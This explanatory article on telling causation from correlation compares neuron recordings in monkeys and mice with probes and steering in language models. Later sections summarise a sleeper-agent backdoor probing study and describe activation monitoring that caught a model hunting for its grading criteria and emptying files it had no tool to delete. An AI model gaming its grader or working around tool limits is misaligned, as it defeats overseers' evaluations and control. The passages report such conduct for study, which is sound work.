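# When internal activity predicts behaviour without causing it: common causes, reverse causation and the experiments that tell them apart

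## How one correlation can have several causal explanations

Neuroscientists record nerve cells while an animal acts. Researchers in AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, record the numbers inside a language model while it produces text. Both often find activity that predicts behaviour. For example, a monkey more often reports upward motion when a certain cell in its visual cortex fires more, and a model more often refuses a request when a certain internal pattern is strong. The activity may help produce the behaviour, a third factor may produce both, or the activity may result from a decision the animal or model has already made. Changing the activity will change the behaviour only in the first case, so the difference matters to anyone who hopes to treat a brain or control a model by acting on its internals.

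Neuroscientists worked on this problem first, mainly in experiments on perceptual decisions in monkeys. Interpretability researchers now face it too, but they have a great advantage because they can set the numbers inside a model to any value and run it again.

### Responses and behaviours

An *internal response* (R) is any quantity that a researcher measures inside a brain or an artificial network. A *behaviour* (B) is something the whole system does that an observer can see from outside.

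The standard case in neuroscience comes from *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (Britten, Newsome and colleagues, 1996). The researchers recorded single cells in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of the visual cortex whose cells respond to movement. Four monkeys watched a cloud of flickering dots for two seconds. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest appeared at random places. The task was hard when few dots moved together. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. Here R is the number of spikes (electrical impulses) that the cell fired while the dots were on, and B is the eye movement. Each cell fires most for one direction of motion, called its *preferred* direction, and the opposite direction is called its *null* direction.

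A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes what token should come next. It does this in a stack of layers. At each token, each layer holds a long list of numbers, the layer's *activations*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this list as a vector h and the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

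h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each token separately. Because each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, a pattern that appears early can persist to the final layer even if no later layer uses it.

A *direction* is a fixed pattern across the activations of a layer, with one weight for each activation. The *projection* onto a direction is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and it measures how strongly the pattern is present. A projection can serve as R, just as a spike count can. Researchers find a refusal direction by averaging the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average over matched prompts that it answers. For a new prompt, R is the projection onto this direction, and B is whether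 the model refuses.

### Two measures of the link

A monkey that sees the same weak motion many times will choose one direction on some trials and the other on the rest, and the cell's spike count also varies. Britten and colleagues split the trials with a given stimulus by the monkey's choice, which gave two overlapping distributions of spike counts. *Choice probability* measures how far apart these distributions are. It is the probability that a count drawn at random from the trials with a preferred-direction choice exceeds a count drawn at random from the others. Suppose a cell fired 12, 15 and 20 spikes on three trials with the preferred choice, and 10, 13 and 14 on three trials with the other choice. The preferred-choice count is higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the choice probability is 7/9, or about 0.78. A value of 0.5 is chance, and at 1 the choice could be predicted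 from the spike count on every trial.

Over 299 cells, the mean was near 0.55. The cells fired about 7 per cent more spikes when the monkey chose their preferred direction. The link was weak in individual cells but far too consistent across the sample to be due to chance.

For networks, researchers usually use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. A linear probe weights the activations, adds a constant and turns the total into a prediction, so for a yes-or-no property it amounts to a direction and a cut-off. Researchers report its accuracy, which is the share of fresh examples it classifies correctly, or its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of "yes" cases above the cut-off against the share of "no" cases above it, as the cut-off moves from high to low. The area equals the probability that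 a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Choice probability is the same measure, and Britten and colleagues computed it from such a curve.

Choice probability and probes differ in how much the researcher holds constant. Choice probability compares trials with the same stimulus, so the stimulus cannot account for the link. As a check, Britten and colleagues repeated exactly the same dot pattern on every trial for some of the cells, and choice probability did not change detectably. A probe usually compares different prompts, because a model's activations at the end of a given prompt are the same on every run, apart from rounding, so R varies only if the prompt varies. Whatever else differs between the prompts may affect both R and B.

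A high score on either measure is not a sign that the activity causes the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. MacDiarmid's group asked whether the model was doing something dangerous and subtracted the activations after the answer "no" from those after "yes" to get a direction. Projecting activations onto this direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99 per cent. The group attributed this to the trigger shifting the activations so much that many directions would have separated the two kinds of prompt. The opposite happens in MT, where cells predict choices only weakly but electrical stimulation biases what monkeys report, as Macke and Nienborg (2019) note in *Choice (-history) correlations in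 sensory cortex*.

### Three graphs for one correlation

Causal graphs make the alternatives exact. A graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y if X influences Y directly, which means, in the account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), by a route that passes through no other variable in the graph. Whether an arrow is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes. In the simplest graphs no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. For R and B there are three basic candidates:

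- R → B: *direct causation*. Variation in R passes on to B.
- R ← Z → B: a *common cause* (or confounder). A third factor Z acts on both, and its ups and downs show in both.
- B → R: *reverse causation*. The behaviour, or the decision behind it, produces the response.

All three explanations could apply to the monkeys. The decision may draw on MT's spikes, so that chance variation in firing influences the choice. A change in the animal's motivation over the session, or input from unrecorded cells, might affect both the spikes and the choice. Or the part of the brain that makes the decision may send signals back to the visual cortex.

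The same holds for a model that refuses requests. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider a layer whose activations predict refusal accurately. An earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. Reverse causation also arises, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Halfway through a refusal, the activations partly reflect the refusing words the model has already written.

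### Seeing a response and setting it

P(B | R) is the probability of the behaviour given that someone has *observed* a certain value of R. P(B | do(R)) is the probability of the behaviour after someone has *set* R to that value, independently of its usual causes. Setting R in this way is called an *intervention*.

The probability of an outcome when we observe a possible cause can differ widely from its probability when we set that cause ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who lacks potassium one day in five without knowing it. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine, but bananas have no effect on migraines. In the entry's example, she gets a migraine on about 65 per cent of the days when she eats a banana and on about 12 per cent of the others. If somebody else decided by coin toss when she ate one, the figure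 would be 26 per cent with or without a banana, because her potassium level would no longer affect whether she ate one.

Mathematically, each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. Intervening on R means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow into R and keeps every arrow out of it. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) defines X as a cause of Y if some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y.

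Joshi and colleagues sort claims about language models along these lines. If R predicts refusal, refusal is *decodable* from that layer, which means a probe can read it out whether or not the model uses it. If changing R changes how often the model refuses, the intervention has an effect, at least on the prompts tested. It is harder to establish what change to R would have made the model refuse in one past case, such as a prompt that drew a harmful answer, because a researcher must also specify what stays fixed in the imagined rerun. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Much of this depends on how readers take verbs like "encodes", which some researchers may use from habit without meaning anything causal.

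### A worked example

Let R and B each take the value 1 (yes) or 0 (no). R = 1 could mean that the projection onto the refusal direction is above some cut-off, and B = 1 that the model refuses. Suppose that a very large number of observations yields these joint probabilities:

| | B = 1 | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| R = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

R is 1 half the time. When R is 1, B is 1 with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8; when R is 0, B is 1 with probability 0.2. A probe that guesses B from R is right 80 per cent of the time, and its AUROC is also 0.8 if ties count as half.

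Direct causation can produce this table. If a fair coin sets R, and B copies R with probability 0.8 and takes the opposite value otherwise, then both are 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The other entries follow in the same way. Reverse causation produces the same table if the coin sets B and R copies B with probability 0.8.

For a common cause, toss the coin for Z. Let R copy Z with probability 0.9 and let B, independently, copy Z with probability 0.875. Both can be 1 because Z is 1 and both copied it correctly, or because Z is 0 and both failed:

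P(R=1, B=1) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.39375 + 0.00625 = 0.4

P(R=1, B=0) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.05625 + 0.04375 = 0.1

The remaining two follow by symmetry. Like 0.9 and 0.875, any copying probabilities a and b that satisfy ab + (1−a)(1−b) = 0.8 give the same table, so infinitely many common causes would fit.

If an experimenter sets R to 1, B still copies R under direct causation, so B is 1 with probability 0.8. Under a common cause, B still copies Z, a fair coin that no longer affects R, so B is 1 with probability 0.5. The probability is also 0.5 under reverse causation, because B is itself a fair coin. If the experimenter sets B to 1 instead, R is 1 with probability 0.8 under reverse causation and 0.5 under the other two explanations.

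| Structure | P(B=1) when R=1 is seen | P(B=1) after do(R=1) | P(R=1) after do(B=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R → B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| R ← Z → B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B → R | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Setting R distinguishes direct causation from the other two structures, but telling those two apart requires the intervention on B. More observations of R and B would not help, because they would only make the estimates of the four joint probabilities more precise, and all three structures imply the same four probabilities.

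In general, if the variables are discrete and we assume nothing about the form of the equations, the probabilities narrow the graph only to a *Markov equivalence class*, the set of all graphs that imply the same independences among the variables. R → B and B → R are always in the same class. With continuous variables, the data can reveal which way the arrow points if the equations are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve, or if the equations are nonlinear and the noise is additive. However, these theorems assume that no hidden factor acts on both variables. That is hard to defend in a brain because, as Macke and Nienborg note, most of a cell's input probably comes from cells outside the recording.

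Measuring Z would help test the common-cause model, but it is hard to know which variable to measure. In that model, when Z = 1, B equals 1 with probability 0.875 whether R is 1 or 0, so the correlation between R and B disappears once Z is held constant.

In a language model, do(R) is an edit to the activations while the model runs. Researchers use three main kinds:

- *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v, so that h becomes h + αv. If v has length 1, this raises the projection by exactly α.
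- *Ablation* removes a response. For a direction w, subtracting (h·w / ‖w‖²) w from h leaves a projection of zero, which is do(R = 0).
- *Patching* replaces activations in one run with those from another run, so that R takes the value it had on a different prompt.

Neuroscientists stimulate cells with electric current or silence them with drugs or light, but they have far less control over the resulting value of R.

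### Why a response that comes first need not be a cause

Reverse causation is possible even if the researcher records R before the animal acts, because the animal may decide well before it moves. In the dot task, the monkey had to wait until the two seconds were over before moving its eyes. If it made up its mind after half a second, later spikes could have been effects of that decision even though they came before the eye movement. Macke and Nienborg point out that spikes from early in such a trial may help to cause the choice while later ones are its consequence.

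Suppose we add the decision to the graph as its own node, D, with arrows to both the response and the movement: R ← D → B. Let D be a fair coin, let the movement always carry out the decision, and let R copy D with probability 0.8. The table of joint probabilities is the same as before. D is a common cause of the response and the movement. The response is also an effect of the decision, which is what researchers usually mean by reverse causation in a case like this.

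The effect of intervening on B depends on whether B is the decision or the movement. If an experimenter could force the monkey's eyes towards one of the lights, R would stay at 0.5, because R never depended on the movement. R would rise to 0.8 only if the experimenter set the decision itself. The reverse-causation row of the table therefore holds if B stands for the decision, and decisions are much harder to set from outside than movements or words.

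Language models have a stricter order of events than brains do, because a later layer cannot affect an earlier one at the same token. Even so, the computation that determines whether the model will refuse may finish in an early layer. A probe on a later layer then detects the result well before the first word of the refusal appears.

Pearl proved a theorem, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry, that the probabilities fix a unique graph if variables can be caused only by earlier ones, no common cause is missing from the set of variables, and some technical conditions hold. An unmeasured decision is such a missing variable. Britten and colleagues therefore looked at how soon the difference in firing appeared, rather than resting their case on the spikes coming before the eye movement. They found the difference within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the cells' response, and argued that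 feedback from a decision would have built up gradually. This counts against feedback at the start of the trial, but a common cause already at work when the dots appear could produce the same early difference.

### Several causes at once

The three graphs are not mutually exclusive. Macke and Nienborg also draw one with arrows in both directions between cell and choice, to allow for the feedback loops found throughout the brain, and another in which the choice and activity on one trial affect those on the next. The useful question is therefore how much of a correlation each arrow explains.

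An example from Weichwald and Peters, with the variables renamed, shows how the parts combine:

Z = noise

R = Z + noise

B = R + 5Z + noise

The noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. R causes B, and Z causes both. An observer who sees R go up by one unit should expect B to be 3.5 units higher, but an experimenter who *sets* R one unit higher raises B by only 1. The other 2.5 comes from Z, which is on average half a unit higher when R is one unit higher, and which has a coefficient of 5 in the equation for B. Somebody who took the correlation for the causal effect would get the direction right but estimate an effect 3.5 times too large. The two parts add up because the equations are linear. If the effect of R depended on the level of Z, there would be no single way to divide the correlation between them.

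Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, found such a mixture within single sites of the monkey brain. They recorded local field potentials, the voltage fluctuations that many cells and their inputs produce around an electrode, in MT and in V4, another visual area. Then they injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby cells from firing. Silenced cells cannot influence the decision, so any link with the choice that remains after the injection must have another source. Choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501, which is chance, for rapid fluctuations (70 to 150 cycles per second), and from 0.526 to 0.521 for somewhat slower ones (30 to 70 cycles). Slower fluctuations still reflected, in part, how the previous trial had turned out.

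The link that survived the drug is more informative than the loss of the rapid signal. Hou and colleagues interpret that loss as a sign that the signal had a causal role, and it is consistent with one. But rapid fluctuations closely track local firing, so a drug that stops the firing would tend to remove them whether or not they affected the choice.

Researchers still disagree about how large each share is. Pletenev, Born and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing Choice Probability*, pooled 150 estimates from 59 macaque studies and found that choice probability depends on how long the stimulus lasts, which counts against models where influence runs only from sensory cells to decision. *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* cites work on a similar task in which feedback accounts for nearly all of the effect. Past choices influence decisions, so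 feedback from the decision should carry a trace of them back to the sensory cells, but the paper's own analysis found no appreciable trace in choice probability. Either feedback contributes very little, or past choices affect the decision by a route separate from the one that feeds back.

A probe on a language model can also pick up a mixture of patterns, only some of which affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large set, to compare the patterns a probe relied on with those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Some patterns were in both groups. Ablating these flipped the model's answer far more often than ablating an equal number that only the probe relied on. Ablating the probe-only patterns changed the probe's reading but left the model's behaviour as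 it was.

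## Common causes of activity and behaviour

A variable Z is a common cause of an internal response R and a behaviour B if it influences R and also influences B by a route that does not pass through R. For example, motion on a screen (Z) drives thousands of cells in a monkey's brain, so it can affect the monkey's choice (B) by routes that do not pass through any particular cell's firing (R). If the motion could affect the choice only through that one cell, the causal graph would be Z → R → B, and the correlation between the cell's firing and the choice would come entirely from the cell's effect on the choice.

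In the pure case there is no arrow between R and B, so holding Z constant removes the correlation. If the influences are linear and the noise in R is independent of the noise in B, the size of the correlation is a product:

corr(R, B) = corr(R, Z) × corr(Z, B)

A common cause that correlates at 0.5 with each of them therefore produces a correlation of 0.25 between them.

### A shared input

The stimulus is the most obvious common cause. Suppose that a cell has no influence on a monkey's choice, that upward motion raises the cell's spike count by one standard deviation compared with downward motion, and that the monkey reports the direction correctly on 90 per cent of trials. If a researcher pooled equal numbers of upward and downward trials, a count from an "up" choice would exceed a count from a "down" choice with a probability of about 0.71. Among trials with the same motion, the probability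 would be 0.5.

This is why Britten and colleagues compared only trials with the same stimulus. Researchers still often pool trials across stimulus strengths, because this gives them more trials. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner describe one such pooled measure, the "grand" choice probability, in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*. It is a single figure for each cell that combines all stimulus strengths, and it rests on the assumption that the choice-related part of the response can be fully separated from the stimulus-driven part. When they reanalysed the MT recordings of Britten and colleagues, they found preliminary evidence that the choice-related part itself changes with the stimulus.

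The sequence of past stimuli can also influence both neural activity and behaviour. In the task used by the International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, a mouse turns a wheel to bring a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen. For blocks of 20 to 100 trials, the stimulus appears on one side with probability 0.8, and the favoured side switches between blocks without warning. On trials with no visible stimulus, the mice still earned a reward 58.7 per cent of the time, which is above chance, so they had learned to use the block in making their choices. The block may also influence their neural activity.

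Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded 621,733 units (single neurons, or clusters that the electrodes could not separate) in 139 mice doing this task. A decoder could predict the mouse's choice from activity in many brain regions, but it might have relied on traces of the stimulus or the block. The researchers therefore also compared trials with the same stimulus and block but different choices. About 4 per cent of neurons still fired differently for left and right turns in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved.

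### A shared state

An animal's alertness, posture, motivation and recent history vary between presentations of the same stimulus, and any of these could alter both firing and choice. For instance, the slower field potentials that Hou and colleagues recorded in MT and V4 partly reflected the outcome of the previous trial.

Movement is easier to measure than most such states because researchers can film it. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 50,000 neurons from mice that had learned to lick left after high tones and right after low ones. The mice had to wait 1.2 seconds between the tones and the lick, while cameras filmed their faces and paws at 300 frames per second. The researchers compressed each frame to 16 numbers and used these to predict the neurons' firing. The video explained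 17.6 per cent of the variance in firing in the medulla, a part of the brainstem that controls movements of the face and mouth, and 10.4 per cent in the midbrain.

During the wait, many mice also made small movements that the task did not require, such as shifting the jaw or swinging a paw. A classifier given only the video could predict the coming lick from these movements. Its AUROC was 0.51, about chance, before the tones began. It averaged 0.66 from midway through the tones to the end of the wait, and reached 0.99 once the mice were licking. The figures differed widely between sessions, and the movements differed between mice. In a session where jaw movements predicted the lick, a neuron that only tracked the position of the jaw would also predict the choice.

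The common cause here is probably the tones or the decision, rather than the movement itself. The video predicted nothing before the tones, so the movements must have arisen from the tones or from the decision, which also produced the lick. The causal graph then runs from the tone or decision to the jaw to the neuron, with a separate arrow from the tone or decision to the lick. Holding the movement constant blocks the route to the neuron, even though the movement is only a step along it.

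Wang and colleagues looked for mismatches between movement and lick, such as trials on which a mouse licked left although its earlier movements resembled those that usually came before a right lick. On these trials, some neurons fired according to the movement and others according to the lick. In the anterolateral motor cortex, a frontal area critical for decisions about licking, neurons that followed the choice outnumbered those that followed the movement by 4.8 to 1. In the medulla, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1. Movement therefore does not account for all choice-related activity. However, the analysis used only correct trials, on which the tone and the lick always agree, so a neuron that responded to the tone alone would have counted as choice-related.

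Macke and Nienborg give a reason to doubt that a general state such as arousal explains choice probabilities in tasks like telling upward from downward motion. Cells that prefer upward motion tend to fire more before "up" choices, and cells that prefer downward motion tend to fire more before "down" choices. If arousal raised firing everywhere and also favoured "up" choices, the upward cells would have choice probabilities above 0.5 and the downward cells below 0.5, and the average over a balanced sample would be 0.5. The argument is much weaker for detection tasks, where an alert animal may both have higher firing rates and report more stimuli. It also does not apply to states that act selectively, such as attention to upward motion.

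Differences between animals can also suggest that choice-related activity comes from outside the perceptual judgement. In *Dissociation of Choice Formation and Choice-Correlated Activity in Macaque Visual Cortex* (2017), Goris, Ziemba and colleagues trained two monkeys to judge the tilt of a striped pattern. Both did well, and their visual neurons were similarly sensitive to tilt, but only one monkey's neurons predicted its choices. The relationship was negative, so that monkey was less likely to choose a neuron's preferred tilt when the neuron fired more. It was also stronger in neurons whose firing had risen in anticipation of the pattern. If choice-related activity were simply noise in the evidence for the decision, it should have appeared in both monkeys, and the relationship should have been positive.

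### Correlated neighbours

Cells in a sensory area share inputs, so when one fires more than usual for a given stimulus, its neighbours tend to do the same. Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014) note in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* that a cell can predict a decision without contributing to it, because its activity fluctuates along with that of cells that do contribute. Whatever makes the cells fluctuate together is a common cause of that cell's activity and the decision.

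Haefner and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived how large this effect can be. They used the standard model of a perceptual decision, in which the brain adds up the responses r of many cells, each with a weight w, to get a *decision variable* d:

d = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The animal makes one choice if d is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Let ρ be the correlation between one cell's response and d over repeats of the same stimulus. If d follows a bell curve centred on the threshold, both choices are equally likely, and the choice probability (CP) follows in three steps.

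In standard deviations from the threshold, d averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, on trials with one choice and −0.80 on trials with the other, a gap of 1.60.

If a cell's response has correlation ρ with d, its average response changes by ρ standard deviations for each standard deviation change in d. Its average response therefore differs between the two choices by 1.60ρ standard deviations.

When two bell curves of the same width lie a small distance δ apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one with probability 0.5 + δ/(2√π), approximately. Putting in δ = 2√(2/π) × ρ gives

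CP ≈ 0.5 + (√2/π)ρ ≈ 0.5 + 0.45ρ

With ρ = 0.2, the choice probability is 0.59. The mean choice probability in MT, about 0.55, corresponds to a ρ of only 0.11.

The weight of the cell appears nowhere in this formula, except through ρ. To see how much it matters, we can write out the covariance that ρ depends on:

cov(rᵢ, d) = wᵢ var(rᵢ) + Σⱼ wⱼ cov(rᵢ, rⱼ), summing over all other cells j

The first term is the cell's own contribution to the decision, and the sum is what it shares with other cells. Giving the cell a weight of zero removes only the first term. Suppose that 1,000 cells feed the decision with equal weights, and compare one of them with a cell of zero weight that correlates with the pool just as strongly as the pool's members correlate with each other:

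| | CP of a cell in the pool | CP of a cell with zero weight |
|---|---|---|
| All cells independent | 0.514 | 0.500 |
| Every pair correlated at 0.04 | 0.591 | 0.589 |

A pairwise correlation of 0.04 is enough to make the two cells almost indistinguishable. A real up-or-down task differs somewhat, because cells that prefer opposite directions have weights of opposite sign, so any fluctuation common to all of them cancels. The relevant quantity is then how much more strongly a cell correlates with cells that share its preference than with those that do not.

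Haefner and colleagues also showed that one can reverse the calculation and infer the weights from choice probabilities and the correlations between cells. In principle, this could distinguish the two cells in the table, but it requires knowing the correlations among the cells that feed the decision, most of which are unrecorded. In the example, it would also depend on detecting a difference of 0.002 in choice probability.

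The reverse calculation also assumes that influence runs only from the sensory cells to the decision. Chicharro and colleagues showed that the relation between choice probability and ρ holds without this assumption, whether the correlation comes from the cell's effect on the decision, from feedback or from a common input. They also extended the formula to cases where the animal makes one choice more often than the other, by multiplying the second term by a factor that depends on the split. This factor is 1 for an even split, about 1.04 for 70:30 and 1.22 for 90:10.

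### Slow drift

Two quantities that each change slowly will often correlate over a session even if nothing connects them. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical demonstration from 2021 in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that the activity of 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Firing rates drift for many reasons, including small movements of the electrode. If a researcher loses a neuron after 100 trials that happened to form one block of the task, the neuron will seem to respond to that block.

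Ordinary significance tests assume that trials are independent. Suppose that two series are unrelated, but within each one, every value correlates at 0.9 with the value before it, and the correlation fades steadily with distance. Over 400 trials, the chance correlation between the series varies as widely as it would over about 42 independent trials. A test that assumes 400 independent trials, with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, would therefore give a significant result about half the time.

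Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that this had misled research on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Several studies had reported that between 10 and 40 per cent of its neurons represent *action values*, the reward that an animal expects from each available action. Researchers estimate these values from the animal's choices and rewards. In the usual model, each trial moves the value of the chosen action part of the way towards the reward just received:

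new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

When the learning rate α is small, the value changes slowly. The standard method tests whether a neuron's spike count is significantly related to the value of exactly one action.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this method to simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random. It classified 42 per cent of them as action-value neurons, when about 10 per cent would be expected by chance. It had classified the same share of simulated neurons that did encode action values. They then paired real recordings with action values from an unrelated simulation. The share classified as action-value neurons was 36 per cent in a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per cent in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

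Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the share of false positives. Longer recordings make chance correlations smaller, but they also lower the threshold for significance. For a true random walk, which never settles around a fixed level, the share of false positives even rises with the number of trials.

A better remedy is to compare each neuron's activity with behaviour from other sessions as well as its own. A neuron that represents action values should be more strongly related to the values in its own session than to those in other sessions. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this *session permutation* test to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32 to 3.6 per cent. The test also accounts for trends that recur in every session, such as growing fatigue,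 because the other sessions contain the same trends. However, it detected only 29 per cent of the simulated neurons that did encode action values.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied using recordings from their earlier rat and monkey experiments. They agreed that the conventional tests produce too many false positives. But in rats, three tests designed to withstand drift still found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area examined except one part of the striatum. Session permutation gave lower counts, though still above chance in several areas. Shin and colleagues suggested that this test may be too strict for such experiments, because sessions with similar block structures have similar action values, so a real action-value neuron will also correlate with action values from the wrong session.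 Their results make it likely that some action-value signals are real, but the older percentages remain unreliable.

A cleaner test is possible when the experimenter generates one of the variables at random. The experimenter draws many new sequences by the same random rule and checks whether the neuron correlates better with the real sequence than with these "pseudosessions". *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) found that this method performed best in simulations of drifting signals. It does not work directly for an animal's own behaviour, which the experimenter does not randomise. Meshulam and colleagues therefore used wheel movements from other sessions as their baseline, and could still decode wheel speed in 163 of 201 brain regions.

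A language model's internal state does not drift from one prompt to the next, because each run starts afresh. Within a text, though, topic and tone persist over many tokens, so ten thousand tokens from ten documents can be closer to ten independent observations than to ten thousand.

### Contrasting texts in language models

The two groups of texts that researchers contrast to find a direction nearly always differ in more than the concept itself, for example in length, topic or register (how formal the language is). Suppose that a text's activations are

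h = c·v + s·u + everything else

where c is how strongly the text expresses the concept and s is how formal it is, while v and u are the directions that carry these two properties. Subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other gives

extracted direction = Δc·v + Δs·u

where Δc and Δs are the average differences between the groups. If v and u are perpendicular and have length 1, and if Δc = 1 and Δs = 0.5, then a text with c = 0 and s = 2 gets the same projection as one with c = 1 and s = 0. The supposed measure of the concept responds to formality as well. If formal prompts also lead the model to behave differently, formality is a common cause of the projection and the behaviour.

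*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, took several steps to guard against common causes such as topic. The researchers asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common. Because every emotion had the same topics, topic alone should not distinguish the resulting averages.

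The resulting directions, which they call emotion vectors, still responded at times to things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore ran the model on emotionally neutral texts and found the principal components of its activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They took enough of these components to cover half of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector:

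cleaned v = v − Σₖ (v·pₖ)pₖ

where each pₖ is one of the components, with length 1. This removes properties that vary a good deal among neutral texts, as length and register probably do. It cannot remove something that varies mainly in emotional stories. Stories about desperate characters may often involve debt or danger, for example, and among the words that the "desperate" vector most favoured was "bankrupt". Whether that belongs to the concept or is a confound is partly a matter of definition.

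Sofroniew and colleagues write that the vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds". They also report that their main findings hold without the cleaning step, which removes some of these confounds. This suggests that the removed confounds don't explain the findings, but the remaining ones still might.

A more direct check kept the text almost fixed. In one prompt, a user reports taking a painkiller, and only the dose changes, from safe to dangerous. The projections onto the emotion vectors changed with the dose. Length, topic and register stayed the same, so they cannot explain the change.

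Even a perfectly clean vector would not show whether the response affects behaviour. The researchers measured Claude's preferences among 64 activities by having it choose between them in pairs. How strongly Claude preferred an activity correlated at 0.71 with the projection onto the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with the projection onto the "hostile" vector. But both the projections and the preferences depend on the description of the activity. A phrase about defrauding elderly people could raise the "hostile" projection and separately lower the preference, which is why the researchers then steered the model with the vectors.

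### Examples chosen because they show both

Two unrelated things will also appear together if someone collects only the cases in which both occur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes a monitoring process that selects transcripts in this way. Researchers chose features (patterns found by a sparse autoencoder) for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. They sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. An automated process grouped the flagged transcripts and dropped groups in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model only reading about the concept. The researchers then filtered the rest for notable or concerning behaviour and reviewed the worst groups by hand.

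In one published episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a file system for the grading criteria for its work. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame was active while it considered doing so.

Such a collection would exist even if features and conduct were unrelated. If 1 per cent of 100,000 transcripts passed the activation threshold and 2 per cent, independently, contained concerning conduct, 20 transcripts would show both. Measuring a correlation would also require knowing how often concerning conduct occurs in transcripts that were not flagged. Anthropic presents the episodes as case studies rather than as a correlation, and they do support its claim that this kind of monitoring can find problems during training.

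### What remains after fixing the input or adjusting for confounders

Holding the stimulus constant removes only the stimulus as a common cause. Other common causes, such as arousal and drift, can still vary. The cells in the table above reached 0.59 with a constant stimulus.

Fixing a language model's prompt rules it out as a common cause, but also fixes the activations at the end of the prompt, so they can't correlate with differences in behaviour between runs. Activations begin to differ once the model has produced some text, because most systems choose each token partly at random. But a token chosen early in the answer is then a common cause of the later activations and the later text. If an answer happens to begin with "Unfortunately", for example, that word may strengthen a refusal direction twenty tokens later and also make a refusal more likely.

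The other obvious remedy is to measure the common cause and adjust for it. If Z accounts for all the confounding, and neither R nor B affects it, the effect of setting R follows from observations alone:

P(B | do(R)) = Σ P(B | R, Z) × P(Z), summing over the values of Z

In the coin-toss example from the previous section, B was 1 with probability 0.875 when Z was 1 and 0.125 when Z was 0, whatever the value of R. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5, which is correct because R has no effect on B.

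Adjusting for a common cause Z fully removes the correlation it creates between activity R and behaviour B only if Z is measured accurately. Suppose R and B each equal Z plus independent noise, where Z and each noise term have variance 1. R and B then correlate at 0.5, and holding Z constant would reduce the correlation to zero. If a researcher has only a noisy reading of Z, equal to Z plus another independent noise term of variance 1, adjusting for that reading lowers the correlation only to 0.33. The researcher could mistake the remaining correlation for a direct link between R and B.

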